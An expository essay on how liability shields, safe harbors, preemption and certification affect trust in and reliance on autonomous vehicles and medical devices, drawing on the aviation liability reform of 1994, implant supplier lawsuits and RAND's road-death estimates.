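# Policies That Speed Public Trust in Autonomous Systems: Liability Shields, Safe Harbors, Certification and Evidence-Based Alternatives

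## Trust, reliance and reliability, and how law can move them apart

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a task with little or no moment-to-moment human control, such as a car that steers itself or software that reads a medical scan. Governments often want people to adopt such systems sooner, and they can use law to encourage this. One example is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in the US House in February 2026. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), describes a draft of the bill. A carmaker would write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the safety case met the Act's requirements, states and cities could no longer restrict the vehicle. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to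 11, and Debbie Dingell, one of its two named sponsors, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still thought it unclear whether the House Energy and Commerce Committee would reach consensus.

If the bill passes, a vehicle that was illegal in a city one day will be legal there the next, though the vehicle itself has not changed. But the new law may change how many people ride in it, how safe they think it is, and how much its maker spends on testing the next version.

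### Belief, behavior and the machine's record

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. A car that handles dry highways almost perfectly may do badly in snow, so a single figure for both is a poor guide to either. Trust is a person's belief that a system will do its task. Reliance is what the person leaves to the system. A passenger who tells a pollster that they distrust autopilots but sleeps through a flight is still relying on one.

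*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual account of how trust and reliance connect. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. A person's beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

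Reliance without much trust is just as common. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes people who rely on a system to save time or cut their workload. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) notes that citizens often have to use a public service whether or not they want AI involved in it.

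Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance means leaving more to a system than its reliability justifies, and disuse means leaving it less. The distinction goes back to *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which called overreliance "misuse". That word is slightly unfortunate because it sounds deliberate and the behavior mostly isn't, as Lee and See's examples show. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew them into a crash. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing whatever benefit the controllers offered.

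Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose an alarm detects every real emergency and goes off wrongly on 1% of ordinary occasions. If a real emergency comes once in 10,000 occasions, the crew hears about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Although a 1% false alarm rate sounds low, the crew will understandably learn to ignore the alarm. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe managers and designers automating a function without thinking about the people who have to work alongside it, so that the human's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse.

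Trust therefore needs to fit the machine, and more trust is not better in itself. Lee and See divide this fit into three parts. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a system can get much worse while its users' trust barely changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the product as a whole. Legal approval is usually crude in both resolution and specificity, because a permit is either in force or not, and it typically covers a product for years, through software changes, rain and roadworks.

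According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate. Adoption figures and opinion polls are therefore weak evidence that a policy has produced well-placed trust, since either can rise for a system that deserves less trust.

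Automation bias, a form of overreliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine misses. Experiments have found it in clinicians. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that human overseers can stay aware of this bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also see a mismatch between the duty, which falls on the company that builds the system, and the bias, which arises in the organization that uses it, where staffing, workload and motivation also play a part.

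### The legal instruments

Some instruments change who pays after an accident. A liability shield stops or limits lawsuits against a maker or user, whether or not that party took care. A safe harbor gives legal protection only to a party that meets stated requirements. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because a court accepts it as true only until the other side proves otherwise. For example, a court might presume that a maker was careful if it followed a standard.

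Other policies change what a company may sell and where. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It can also act as a liability shield, because the displaced law may include the right to sue. Under enforcement discretion, a regulator announces that it will not enforce a rule against a class of products. The rule remains law, and the regulator can in principle decide to enforce it later. A regulatory sandbox waives specified rules for a limited time during a supervised trial.

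Certification is a formal statement by a regulator or approved body that a product or process meets a standard. California will try a voluntary version for AI under SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A California State Senate press release describes a system of "Independent Verification Organizations" that will assess AI systems and models. A certificate gives buyers information. It doesn't grant permission or immunity by itself, but lawmakers can base a permission or a safe harbor on it.

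For cars, it matters which of two kinds of automation the law is dealing with. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades vehicle automation from 0 to 5. Driver assistance, Level 2, can steer and control speed but needs a human to supervise at all times. A driverless system, Level 4, drives without a human in set conditions, which might be certain streets in certain weather. The person who relies on driver assistance is also its safety backup. Passengers in a driverless car are not, and neither are nearby cyclists, who never chose to rely on the system.

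### From a legal rule to an accident

The worry about laws that speed adoption rests on a chain of effects. A legal rule changes how much care a maker takes and how it markets the product, which affects how far users trust it. Trust affects what users leave to the system, and that, together with the system's reliability, determines how many accidents happen. The hopeful case relies on the same chain. Clear rules encourage investment and testing, people come to trust good systems, and they hand over tasks that they did worse themselves. Each link can fail, and most can also work in reverse.

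A company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, and a liability shield weakens that reason. How much depends on the other pressures on the company, such as the cost of a recall or the loss of customers after a bad crash. Makers also help write the rules. An industry group representing Waymo and other carmakers pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act against resistance from unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

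A rule can also affect how much people trust a product they have never used. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust without having met them because of the profession's education and regulation. Certification is meant to build trust in products in the same way. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification can give buyers a usable signal while legislation catches up, though it concedes that the signal may have little effect if buyers don't care.

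An experiment suggests that trust in an automated adviser depends more on its results than on certification or proof. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people online to imagine investing an inheritance through their bank. One group got an automated adviser with no further information about it, a second got one certified by a reliable agency, and a third got one with a mathematical proof that it took their investment preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. The researchers expected trust in the automated advisers to rise from the first group to the third, but it hardly changed. Trust shifted substantially after participants learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. People put somewhat more money with the mathematically verified adviser, but the difference was only descriptive.

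Participants used imaginary money in a single session, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people treat a certified product after a year of use. Tausch and colleagues also cite mixed earlier work, including studies in which seals on shopping websites did raise trust. If the finding holds up, certificates that people ignore will neither lead to overreliance nor speed adoption.

It is also not entirely clear whether trust comes before the acceptance of risk or after it. Laux and colleagues review evidence that people who trust the institutions managing a risk find the risk more acceptable, and other evidence that trust follows from a favorable view of the technology. In the first case, people have to trust a government before its approval can make them more willing to accept the risk. In the second, how the machines perform will matter more than who approved them.

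Trust leads people to rely on a system, and relying on it builds their trust. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. A law that gets people to start using a system can therefore raise their trust in it later, even if the law itself did not convince anyone that the system was trustworthy.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Lack of trust in AI could impede its adoption* (2025), a foresight paper from the Canadian government, warns that "one significant failure" could erode trust and slow adoption. A policy that rushes out a weak system may therefore discourage people from using the better system that follows it. It is hard to tell from the available counts whether overreliance is already causing more harm. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures,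 and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. But reports also increase when more people use a technology and more journalists write about it, and nobody knows how many uses went well.

### Why a more reliable system can be more dangerous

The last link, from reliance to accidents, is the easiest to misjudge, because a more reliable system can lead to more accidents if drivers pay less attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver-assistance system needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99% of those cases. One failure then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. The maker improves the system until it needs intervention only once every 2,000 miles, but drivers notice the improvement, pay less attention and catch only 95%. One failure now goes uncaught every 40,000 miles, so uncaught failures are two and a half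 times as frequent even though the system fails half as often.

The general rule is short. If $f$ is the number of failures per mile and $c$ the share that the driver catches, the rate of uncaught failures is

$$u = f \times (1 - c).$$

Halving $f$ helps only if the share of misses, $1 - c$, less than doubles. When drivers are attentive, that share is so small that a fall in $c$ from 99% to 98% doubles it.

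| System needs rescue once every | Driver catches | One uncaught failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 99% | 100,000 miles |
| 2,000 miles | 98% | 100,000 miles |
| 2,000 miles | 95% | 40,000 miles |
| 5,000 miles | 95% | 100,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | nothing (no one is watching) | 100,000 miles |

The bottom row shows a driverless car, which has to be a hundred times as reliable as the first system to match that system with its attentive driver.

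Studies of drivers are needed to show whether attention slips like this in cars, and the answer may differ from person to person. A laboratory result reported by Lee and See suggests that trusting people are not always the careless ones. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Both figures are far below the 95% in the example, though a laboratory monitoring task is quite different from driving.

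Whether faster adoption is beneficial also depends on how many miles people drive with the system and how safely they would have driven those miles without it. Over a million miles, the original system lets through 10 failures and the improved one 25. If a friendlier law also doubles the miles that people drive with the improved system, it lets through 50. Suppose an unaided driver makes an equally serious mistake every 30,000 miles. Then the improved system is safer than no system, even with inattentive drivers, and delaying adoption leads to more deaths. If an unaided driver makes such a mistake only every 60,000 miles, the original system is safer than unaided driving, but the improved system is worse than no system despite being more reliable than the original.

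A regulator who tests only the machine would rate the second version twice as good as the first. To detect the problem, the regulator has to test the machine and its driver together on the road, after the marketing has influenced the driver.

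## Why governments try to speed adoption

Testing a machine and its driver together on the road takes time, and people keep dying in ordinary cars during the tests. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, made this point in 2016, citing 35,200 road deaths the year before: "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." Supporters of faster adoption also argue that lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, and that people learn how to make a product safe largely by using it.

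### The cost of waiting

In their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, tried to estimate how waiting for safer driverless cars would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model calculates the deaths each year with and without the cars, using assumptions the user supplies, such as how much people will travel and how fast the cars will improve, so its results are not forecasts.

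RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. Most buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of American miles. But they improve as they drive, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in most of the 500 scenarios in the short run and in all of them in the long run.

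Some simple arithmetic shows where the gap comes from. The lives saved in a year are roughly

$$L = D \times s \times g,$$

where $D$ is the number of road deaths without driverless cars, $s$ is the share of miles they drive and $g$ is how much safer they are. Take 37,000 deaths a year, about the 2016 figure. Cars that are 10% safer and drive a tenth of all miles save 370 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles save more than 26,000. Early release therefore achieves very little in its first years. It pays off later, because many people already own the cars by the time the cars are good.

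The table applies the formula to RAND's two scenarios and to two variations. It holds $D$ at 37,000 and assumes that use and safety rise linearly. Cars introduced when nearly perfect take 30 years to reach 80% of miles, as in RAND's second scenario. RAND's totals are higher, at least partly because people travel more in its scenarios, but the ratio between the first two rows is almost the same as RAND's.

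| Path | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| On sale in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| On sale in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| On sale in 2026 at 90% safer, after six years of testing | 770,000 |
| On sale in 2020, withdrawn after a backlash in 2025, back in 2045 at 90% safer | 280,000 |

The third row is the most open to challenge. If companies could make the cars nearly perfect in six years with small test fleets, waiting would do almost no harm. Kalra and Groves accept that rapid improvement without wide deployment would make the two policies comparable, but they find it implausible because driving software improves with miles, and small fleets with trained safety drivers accumulate miles slowly. That is a reasonable guess about engineering, but the model can't test it.

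The fourth row is about trust. Groves warned in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that if the public was not ready for deaths, the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years." A freeze that long would make early release worse than waiting. But on the table's numbers, and assuming that nearly perfect cars never provoke a backlash, waiting until 2040 is better only if the chance of a freeze exceeds about three in four. Kalra's conclusion was milder than the report's title. She thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

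The "average human driver" figure includes drivers who are drunk or speeding, so a sober, careful driver may be far more than 10% safer than average, and would be worse off in the early car. The number of lives saved in the first years therefore depends on who switches. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had become safer than a human driver, though crash records from driverless fleets now provide part of one. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and stated that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

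### Lawsuits and the small airplane

Manufacturers may stop selling a product even though regulators have approved it. The usual American example is the small airplane. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that annual sales in general aviation, which covers civilian aircraft outside scheduled airline service, fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Sales of piston-engine planes fell from about 14,000 to 555. The industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992.

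Airplanes last for decades, and a maker could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever built. Cessna, once the world's largest maker of piston planes, stopped building them in 1986. Its chairman said in 1994 that exposure to lawsuits was "the sole reason" the company's production lines had closed. Even after it stopped, Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Another maker, Beech, reviewed 203 crashes over four years, none of which federal investigators had blamed on a design or manufacturing defect. Beech won most of the resulting cases, but defending them cost an average of $530,000 each.

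Fear of lawsuits could also keep better parts out of planes. Before 1985, Unison Industries was developing an electronic ignition that would have improved engines and cut maintenance. It decided not to sell the ignition because a better product might help plaintiffs argue that the old ones were defective. Unison brought electronic ignitions to market after Congress limited lawsuits in 1994.

Trial lawyers and consumer advocates instead blamed the decline on the industry's overproduction in the late 1970s, the two recessions that followed, a fall in the number of pilots, and a temporary luxury tax. Critics also pointed out that Cessna and Beech together were making about $100 million a year and had good commercial reasons to prefer business jets. Rodriguez, a licensed pilot who favors the 1994 law, answers that jets had higher profit margins and professional pilots, so they could bear legal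 costs that small planes could not.

The timing supports the critics. Shipments had already dropped below 2,000 by 1984, Helland and Tabarrok (2006) report in *Crash and Learn*, two years before Cessna quit. But the legal bill came largely from old planes, so it didn't shrink when sales did. A bill of $200 million is about $11,000 per plane when spread over 18,000 new planes, but more than $215,000 when spread over 928. These are extremes, and estimates of what liability actually added to the price of a new plane run from $50,000 to $100,000. Still, a slump that began for ordinary reasons may have made a bearable legal bill ruinous.

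The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against makers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna opened a new factory in 1996, Piper came out of bankruptcy, and sales averaged about 3,000 a year by 2001. Alexander Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that "the industry was indeed revitalized." Sales had tripled from their low but were still a sixth of their peak, which suggests that lawsuits were not the only reason for the collapse. But makers could still be sued over newer planes, so the law's effects don't show what would happen without any liability.

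### The implant makers who lost their suppliers

Medical implants are a cleaner test, because legal risk rose suddenly for companies that had done little to cause it. Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but the implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each device. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

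DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In an industry survey from the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Heart valve and pacemaker companies with no connection to Vitek had to search for materials.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, measured the effect of liability risk on new inventions. They sorted US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow classes, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. They then used a difference-in-differences method, comparing classes consisting mostly of implants with other device classes before and after 1990. They used the other devices to estimate how implant patenting would probably have changed without the increase in liability risk. By that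 estimate, implant classes would have averaged 1.54 patents a year after 1990, but they averaged about 0.56 fewer, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap grew to almost 0.9 patents a year by 1995.

Galasso and Luo used foreign companies to check whether patients had simply lost interest in implants. Those companies sold to the same worried patients under the same American law but could buy materials abroad more easily. American companies' patenting still fell relative to theirs. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall noticeably, which makes sense because implants were a tiny part of their business. In the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022) again conclude that the effect on implants was large and negative.

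The 2019 draft estimates that the absence of these devices costs at least $4.1 billion a year. That estimate doesn't subtract the harm some of them would have done, and the episode began when an approved, popular device failed.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers of materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered relative to other devices four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as illustrative and don't claim to have measured the Act's effect. The shield is narrow, since patients can still sue the implant maker. But if the maker is bankrupt, as Vitek was, they may be unable to collect damages from anyone.

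The evidence does not show that lawsuits generally discourage invention. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that lawsuits over a medical device reduced new products in that category but did not slow companies' patenting, and seemed to push companies toward safer devices. The two earlier large studies it reviews, one of them also by Galasso and Luo, found that more liability on average went with more research spending or more patents, partly because companies invest in safer designs.

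Galasso and Luo expect the implant problem to recur where a large supplier earns little from a risky market, the harm is hard to predict, and the small companies it supplies would go bankrupt before paying their victims. They mention artificial intelligence and robotics as likely examples. A company that supplies a start-up with a sensor or a general-purpose AI model could be in DuPont's position. The argument supports protecting that supplier, but it is much weaker for the start-up that designs and sells the robot.

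### Learning from use

RAND's case depends on driverless cars getting safer through use, and Helland and Tabarrok looked for something similar in aircraft. They begin with fenfluramine, a drug the FDA approved in 1973. Doctors prescribed little of it until the 1990s, when they combined it with another drug as a diet aid. Serious heart-valve damage came to light only after that. A trial with 5,000 patients is too small to catch a rare side effect.

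One aircraft owner's experience reaches others in fairly clear ways. Mechanics doing required inspections report faults to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order everyone who owns that model to replace a part or avoid a maneuver. Owners also form "type clubs" to swap advice about maintaining and flying a particular model.

Comparing popular models with rare ones would prove little, since buyers may have chosen the popular models for their safety. Helland and Tabarrok used the 1994 law to avoid this problem. When a plane turned 18, its owner lost the right to sue the maker and had more reason to be careful. In a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, that extra care also made other planes of the same model safer. For every additional 1,000 planes of a model that passed the cutoff, the chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 0.6%.

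That is a 0.6% reduction in an already low accident rate. About 2,250 of the 210,000 general aviation aircraft in the US, or roughly 1%, had an accident in an average year, so the gain is about one fewer accident a year for every 15,000 planes. The paper's conclusion also attributes the result to adding aircraft in general, but the main regression doesn't really support that, because the total number of planes of a model had no statistically significant effect. The gain came from planes whose owners could no longer sue. As the number of these planes grew, mechanics and owners filed more fault reports and the FAA issued more safety orders. The benefit was smaller for models that had been around for a long time, presumably because less remained to discover.

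Aircraft became safer through use when owners had a reason to look for faults and somewhere to report them. A passenger in a driverless taxi has little reason to look for faults and few ways to report them. The operating company has to learn from its own records, and its competitors can't learn from those records unless it shares them.

Helland and Tabarrok also found more accidents among planes whose makers had gone out of business, which suggests that driving a company out of the market can hurt people who still use its products. But this comparison doesn't rely on the 1994 law, and the difference shrinks by more than half when they compare planes of the same model. Two years later, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, they studied how the law had affected owners' own accidents.

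### Trust as an official aim

The US government's 2025 policy on its own use of AI explicitly aims for both speed and public trust. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office (OMB), instructs federal agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" and to publish strategies that "elevate AI adoption and innovation as a priority." The memorandum it replaced had "Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management" in its title; the new title puts innovation first and replaces risk management with public trust.

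In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, complained of a "widening gap in adopting AI" and blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. He said the new policies showed a commitment to "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI." On this view, government use of AI will lead people to trust it.

The memorandum is more cautious than its title suggests. OMB warns agencies against rapid innovation at the expense of the public or its trust. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. They must also have a plan to discontinue such a system when it performs badly, and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. But M-25-21 covers only AI that agencies themselves use, so these safeguards don't apply to a car or a medical program that a company sells to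 the public.

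## Liability shields and who takes more or less care under them

The threat of lawsuits helps protect people who use a company's cars or medical software. A liability shield moves some or all of the cost of injuries from the maker to the injured person, an insurer or another defendant, without reducing the cost itself. Whether accidents increase depends on how the maker and those who now bear more of the cost change their behavior.

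### The maker's side

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 units of a device causes a $1 million injury, so the average harm is $100 per unit. A better sensor would add $40 to the cost of each unit and halve the harm. A maker that pays for all the harm would fit the sensor because doing so saves $50 per unit in damages. A maker that pays for only half the harm would save only $25, so it would leave the sensor out, even though the sensor prevents more harm than it costs.

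The maker fits the sensor only if it expects to pay more than 80% of the harm, so a fairly modest shield is enough to stop the maker from fitting it. If the sensor cost $10, the maker would fit it if it expected to pay more than 20%. Partial shields therefore discourage expensive precautions first.

A shielded maker may still fit the sensor if its customers want it. Buyers who bore the harm themselves and knew what the sensor did would pay up to $50 more for it. But few buyers know this much about a product, and the person who gets hurt may be a pedestrian, who has no say in which sensor a carmaker chooses.

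Bankruptcy can also work like a liability shield. An uninsured start-up with $600,000 in assets can pay at most 60% of a $1 million judgment, so it too will leave out the $40 sensor.

### What can stand in for lawsuits

The risk of losing sales can give makers some of the same incentive to take care that damages do. For 10,000 units, the sensors cost $400,000 in total and cut the expected number of accidents from one to 0.5. A maker that pays half the damages will fit them only if each accident also costs it at least $300,000 in lost business. With a complete shield, that loss must be at least $800,000. A company might lose that much business after a plane crash on the evening news, but it would lose none after a failure that nobody connects with its product.

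Power morcellators, which surgeons used to cut up tissue inside the body, could spread cancer cells. Horvath notes in *Medical Device Dangers* (2026) that nobody reported this in the 22 years after the FDA first cleared one. Companies also have commercial reasons not to look for such problems, because the main trial for a new high-risk device costs about $31 million and takes nearly five years, and a bad result can ruin the product. Horvath, a law professor and former physician, values lawsuits largely because they push companies to investigate risks and can force them to disclose what they already know.

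Regulators have to learn of a problem before they can order a recall. The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from medical device makers and normally publishes them. From 1999 to 2019, it let makers of about 100 types of device file summary reports that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo count 5.8 million hidden reports, against 8.2 million public ones over the same period. The FDA had set up the program because it couldn't keep up with the reports. A former official recalled about 15 staff reviewing the thousands that arrived each month.

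Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over a device became more likely as public reports accumulated, while hidden reports had no effect. Customers couldn't have reacted to the hidden reports either. Keeping accident reports secret therefore weakens both lawsuits and reputation as incentives to take care, and leaves only a regulator that may be short of staff.

Lawsuits can also delay improvements. Galasso and Luo found that companies facing mass lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, filed about 40% fewer applications for new products. Applications recovered around the second year after the litigation ended. One likely reason for the drop is the fear that kept Unison's electronic ignition off the market.

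### The user's side

Users also choose how much care to take, and someone who expects compensation has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the device's owner can do a check that costs $10 in time and prevents $30 of harm, with or without the sensor. The table shows what the maker and owner each do as the maker's share of the harm changes.

| Maker pays | Maker fits the $40 sensor | Owner does the $10 check | Harm per unit | Harm plus precautions |
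|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | no | $50 | $90 |
| 75% | no | no | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | no | yes | $70 | $80 |
| 0% | no | yes | $70 | $80 |

In this example, a complete shield costs society less than full liability because the owner's check saves more, net of its cost, than the sensor does. The 75% split costs the most because neither side bears enough of the loss to act. If both acted, the total would be $70, but no split leads both to do so.

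Helland and Tabarrok give the general version. Let $s$ be the share of the loss $L$ that the maker pays. Let $\Pi$ be the probability that no accident happens, which rises with the maker's care $q$ and the user's care $e$. Each side adds care until the last bit costs as much as it saves that side:

$$s\,L\,\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial q} = C'(q), \qquad (1-s)\,L\,\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial e} = g'(e).$$

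Here $C$ and $g$ are the costs of care to the maker and the user. Both would take the right amount of care only if each faced the whole loss $L$, which no value of $s$ can achieve. Courts can partly fix this by reducing the damages awarded to careless users. The model also treats the loss as money, but a user who dies in the accident can't collect damages, so users have reasons to be careful even when the maker is fully liable.

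Lowering $s$ makes the maker less careful and the user more careful, so the number of accidents can rise or fall. A researcher can measure the user's response alone only in a case where the maker's care cannot change.

### What pilots did when they lost the right to sue

The 1994 aircraft law was such a case, because its shield began only when a plane turned 18, long after the maker had designed and built it. The shield applied to about 65% of the fleet as soon as the law passed, and to each remaining plane when it turned 18.

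Helland and Tabarrok found in a 2012 article that a plane's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by about 13.6% when its maker's liability ended, as Tabarrok reported on Marginal Revolution.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft has slightly smaller estimates. Comparing planes over 18 with younger planes before and after 1994, allowing for age, model and year, gave a fall of 11.2%. Measuring what happened as planes turned 18, using only the years after 1994, gave a fall of about 11.6%. As a check, they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, and the effect disappeared. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

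The draft also finds that owners and pilots reduced the share of planes in active use by about 5%. Night flying fell by 67% in the main estimate, though it had made up only about 13% of hours before. Flying at night is much more dangerous, with 28% of night accidents killing someone, compared with 15% of daytime accidents.

Care was harder to measure because records of seat belts and inspections came from planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone. Such accidents should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally often, so the pilots in them are a rough sample of all pilots. Among these accidents, the law raised the chance that a plane had passed an inspection in the last year by 14.5%. Crews also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

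Some of the results need caution because the study counts accidents per plane per year, a rate that can fall when planes fly less, even if flying is no safer. If the 5% of planes that stopped flying had been as accident-prone as the rest, their absence alone would explain nearly half of the fall in accidents reported in the draft. Helland and Tabarrok think modest changes in how much and how people flew were largely responsible for the fall.

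It is also unclear how many lives the law saved. The draft estimates about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year, but the estimate of deaths assumes that fatal crashes fell at the same rate as other accidents. When the draft separates accidents by severity, only minor ones fell, by almost 100%, which Helland and Tabarrok considered too large a drop to be credible. Tabarrok's summary of the published version reports that major accidents without a mechanical failure also fell. Pilots already had a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes, so one would expect a change in the right to sue to affect minor accidents more.

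Still, the study counts against the view that liability shields generally cause overreliance. Owners who lost the right to sue relied less on their old planes. They retired some, kept others on the ground at night and inspected more of them.

But these pilots were unusual. They had licenses, had to take a flight review every two years and decided for themselves when to fly and how well to maintain the plane. They also knew about the rule, because pilots' associations had lobbied hard for it. Helland and Tabarrok point out that aviation is heavily regulated and that its users have plenty of safety information, so they doubt that owners of other products would necessarily respond in the same way.

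The law had limits that most proposed shields for new technology lack. People on the ground could still sue the maker if an old plane hit them, and so could patients on board for medical treatment. Makers that had knowingly misled the aviation regulator about a relevant safety problem lost their protection. But ordinary passengers lost the right to sue the maker, despite having no control over the plane's maintenance, and had to seek compensation from the pilot or owner.

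The 18-year cutoff also preserved most of the maker's incentive to design new planes well. At 5% interest, a dollar of damages due in 20 years is worth about 38 cents at the design stage, while a dollar due in one year is worth about 95 cents. A shield that covers a product from its first day also removes the damages due in the early years, which have the higher present value. The study can't show how makers would respond to such a shield because it assumes their level of care doesn't change.

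The law also gave no one a reason to trust a plane more, because owners knew that a plane doesn't become safer when it turns 18. A shield for a new technology, by contrast, often accompanies a government approval, which reassures people. A buyer may hear about the approval without learning of the shield.

### Medical devices and the right to sue

US medical device law combines approval with a liability shield in this way, but only for some devices. In 1976 Congress barred states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The law didn't make clear whether a jury award under state law counted as such a requirement.

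In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to one already on the market. The Court reasoned that this kind of clearance had not set any safety requirements for the particular device. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) was about a catheter that burst during an operation to open Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the Riegels' claims. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke a federal requirement, for instance by departing from the approved design. Members of Congress introduced three bills in 2009 and 2010 to overturn the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, but none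 became law.

The main argument for the shield is that the FDA considers everyone a device might help or hurt, while a jury sees one injured person. The argument is strongest when the FDA has examined the version of the device that caused the injury. But makers often modify approved devices, some dozens or hundreds of times, and the FDA approves these changes through shorter reviews that rarely require a clinical trial. Horvath observes that the modified devices keep the same protection from lawsuits, so neither the FDA nor the courts give their makers much reason to study the new risks.

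Recalls can protect future patients from a bad device, but they don't compensate those it has already hurt, and they don't restore the right to sue either. Baird (2024), on a blog about drug and device law, cites a case from that year in which a patient sued over a defibrillator that Medtronic had recalled because its battery might run down early. An Alabama federal court held that federal law still barred the claims. Baird's explanation is that a recall doesn't show the maker broke an FDA requirement.

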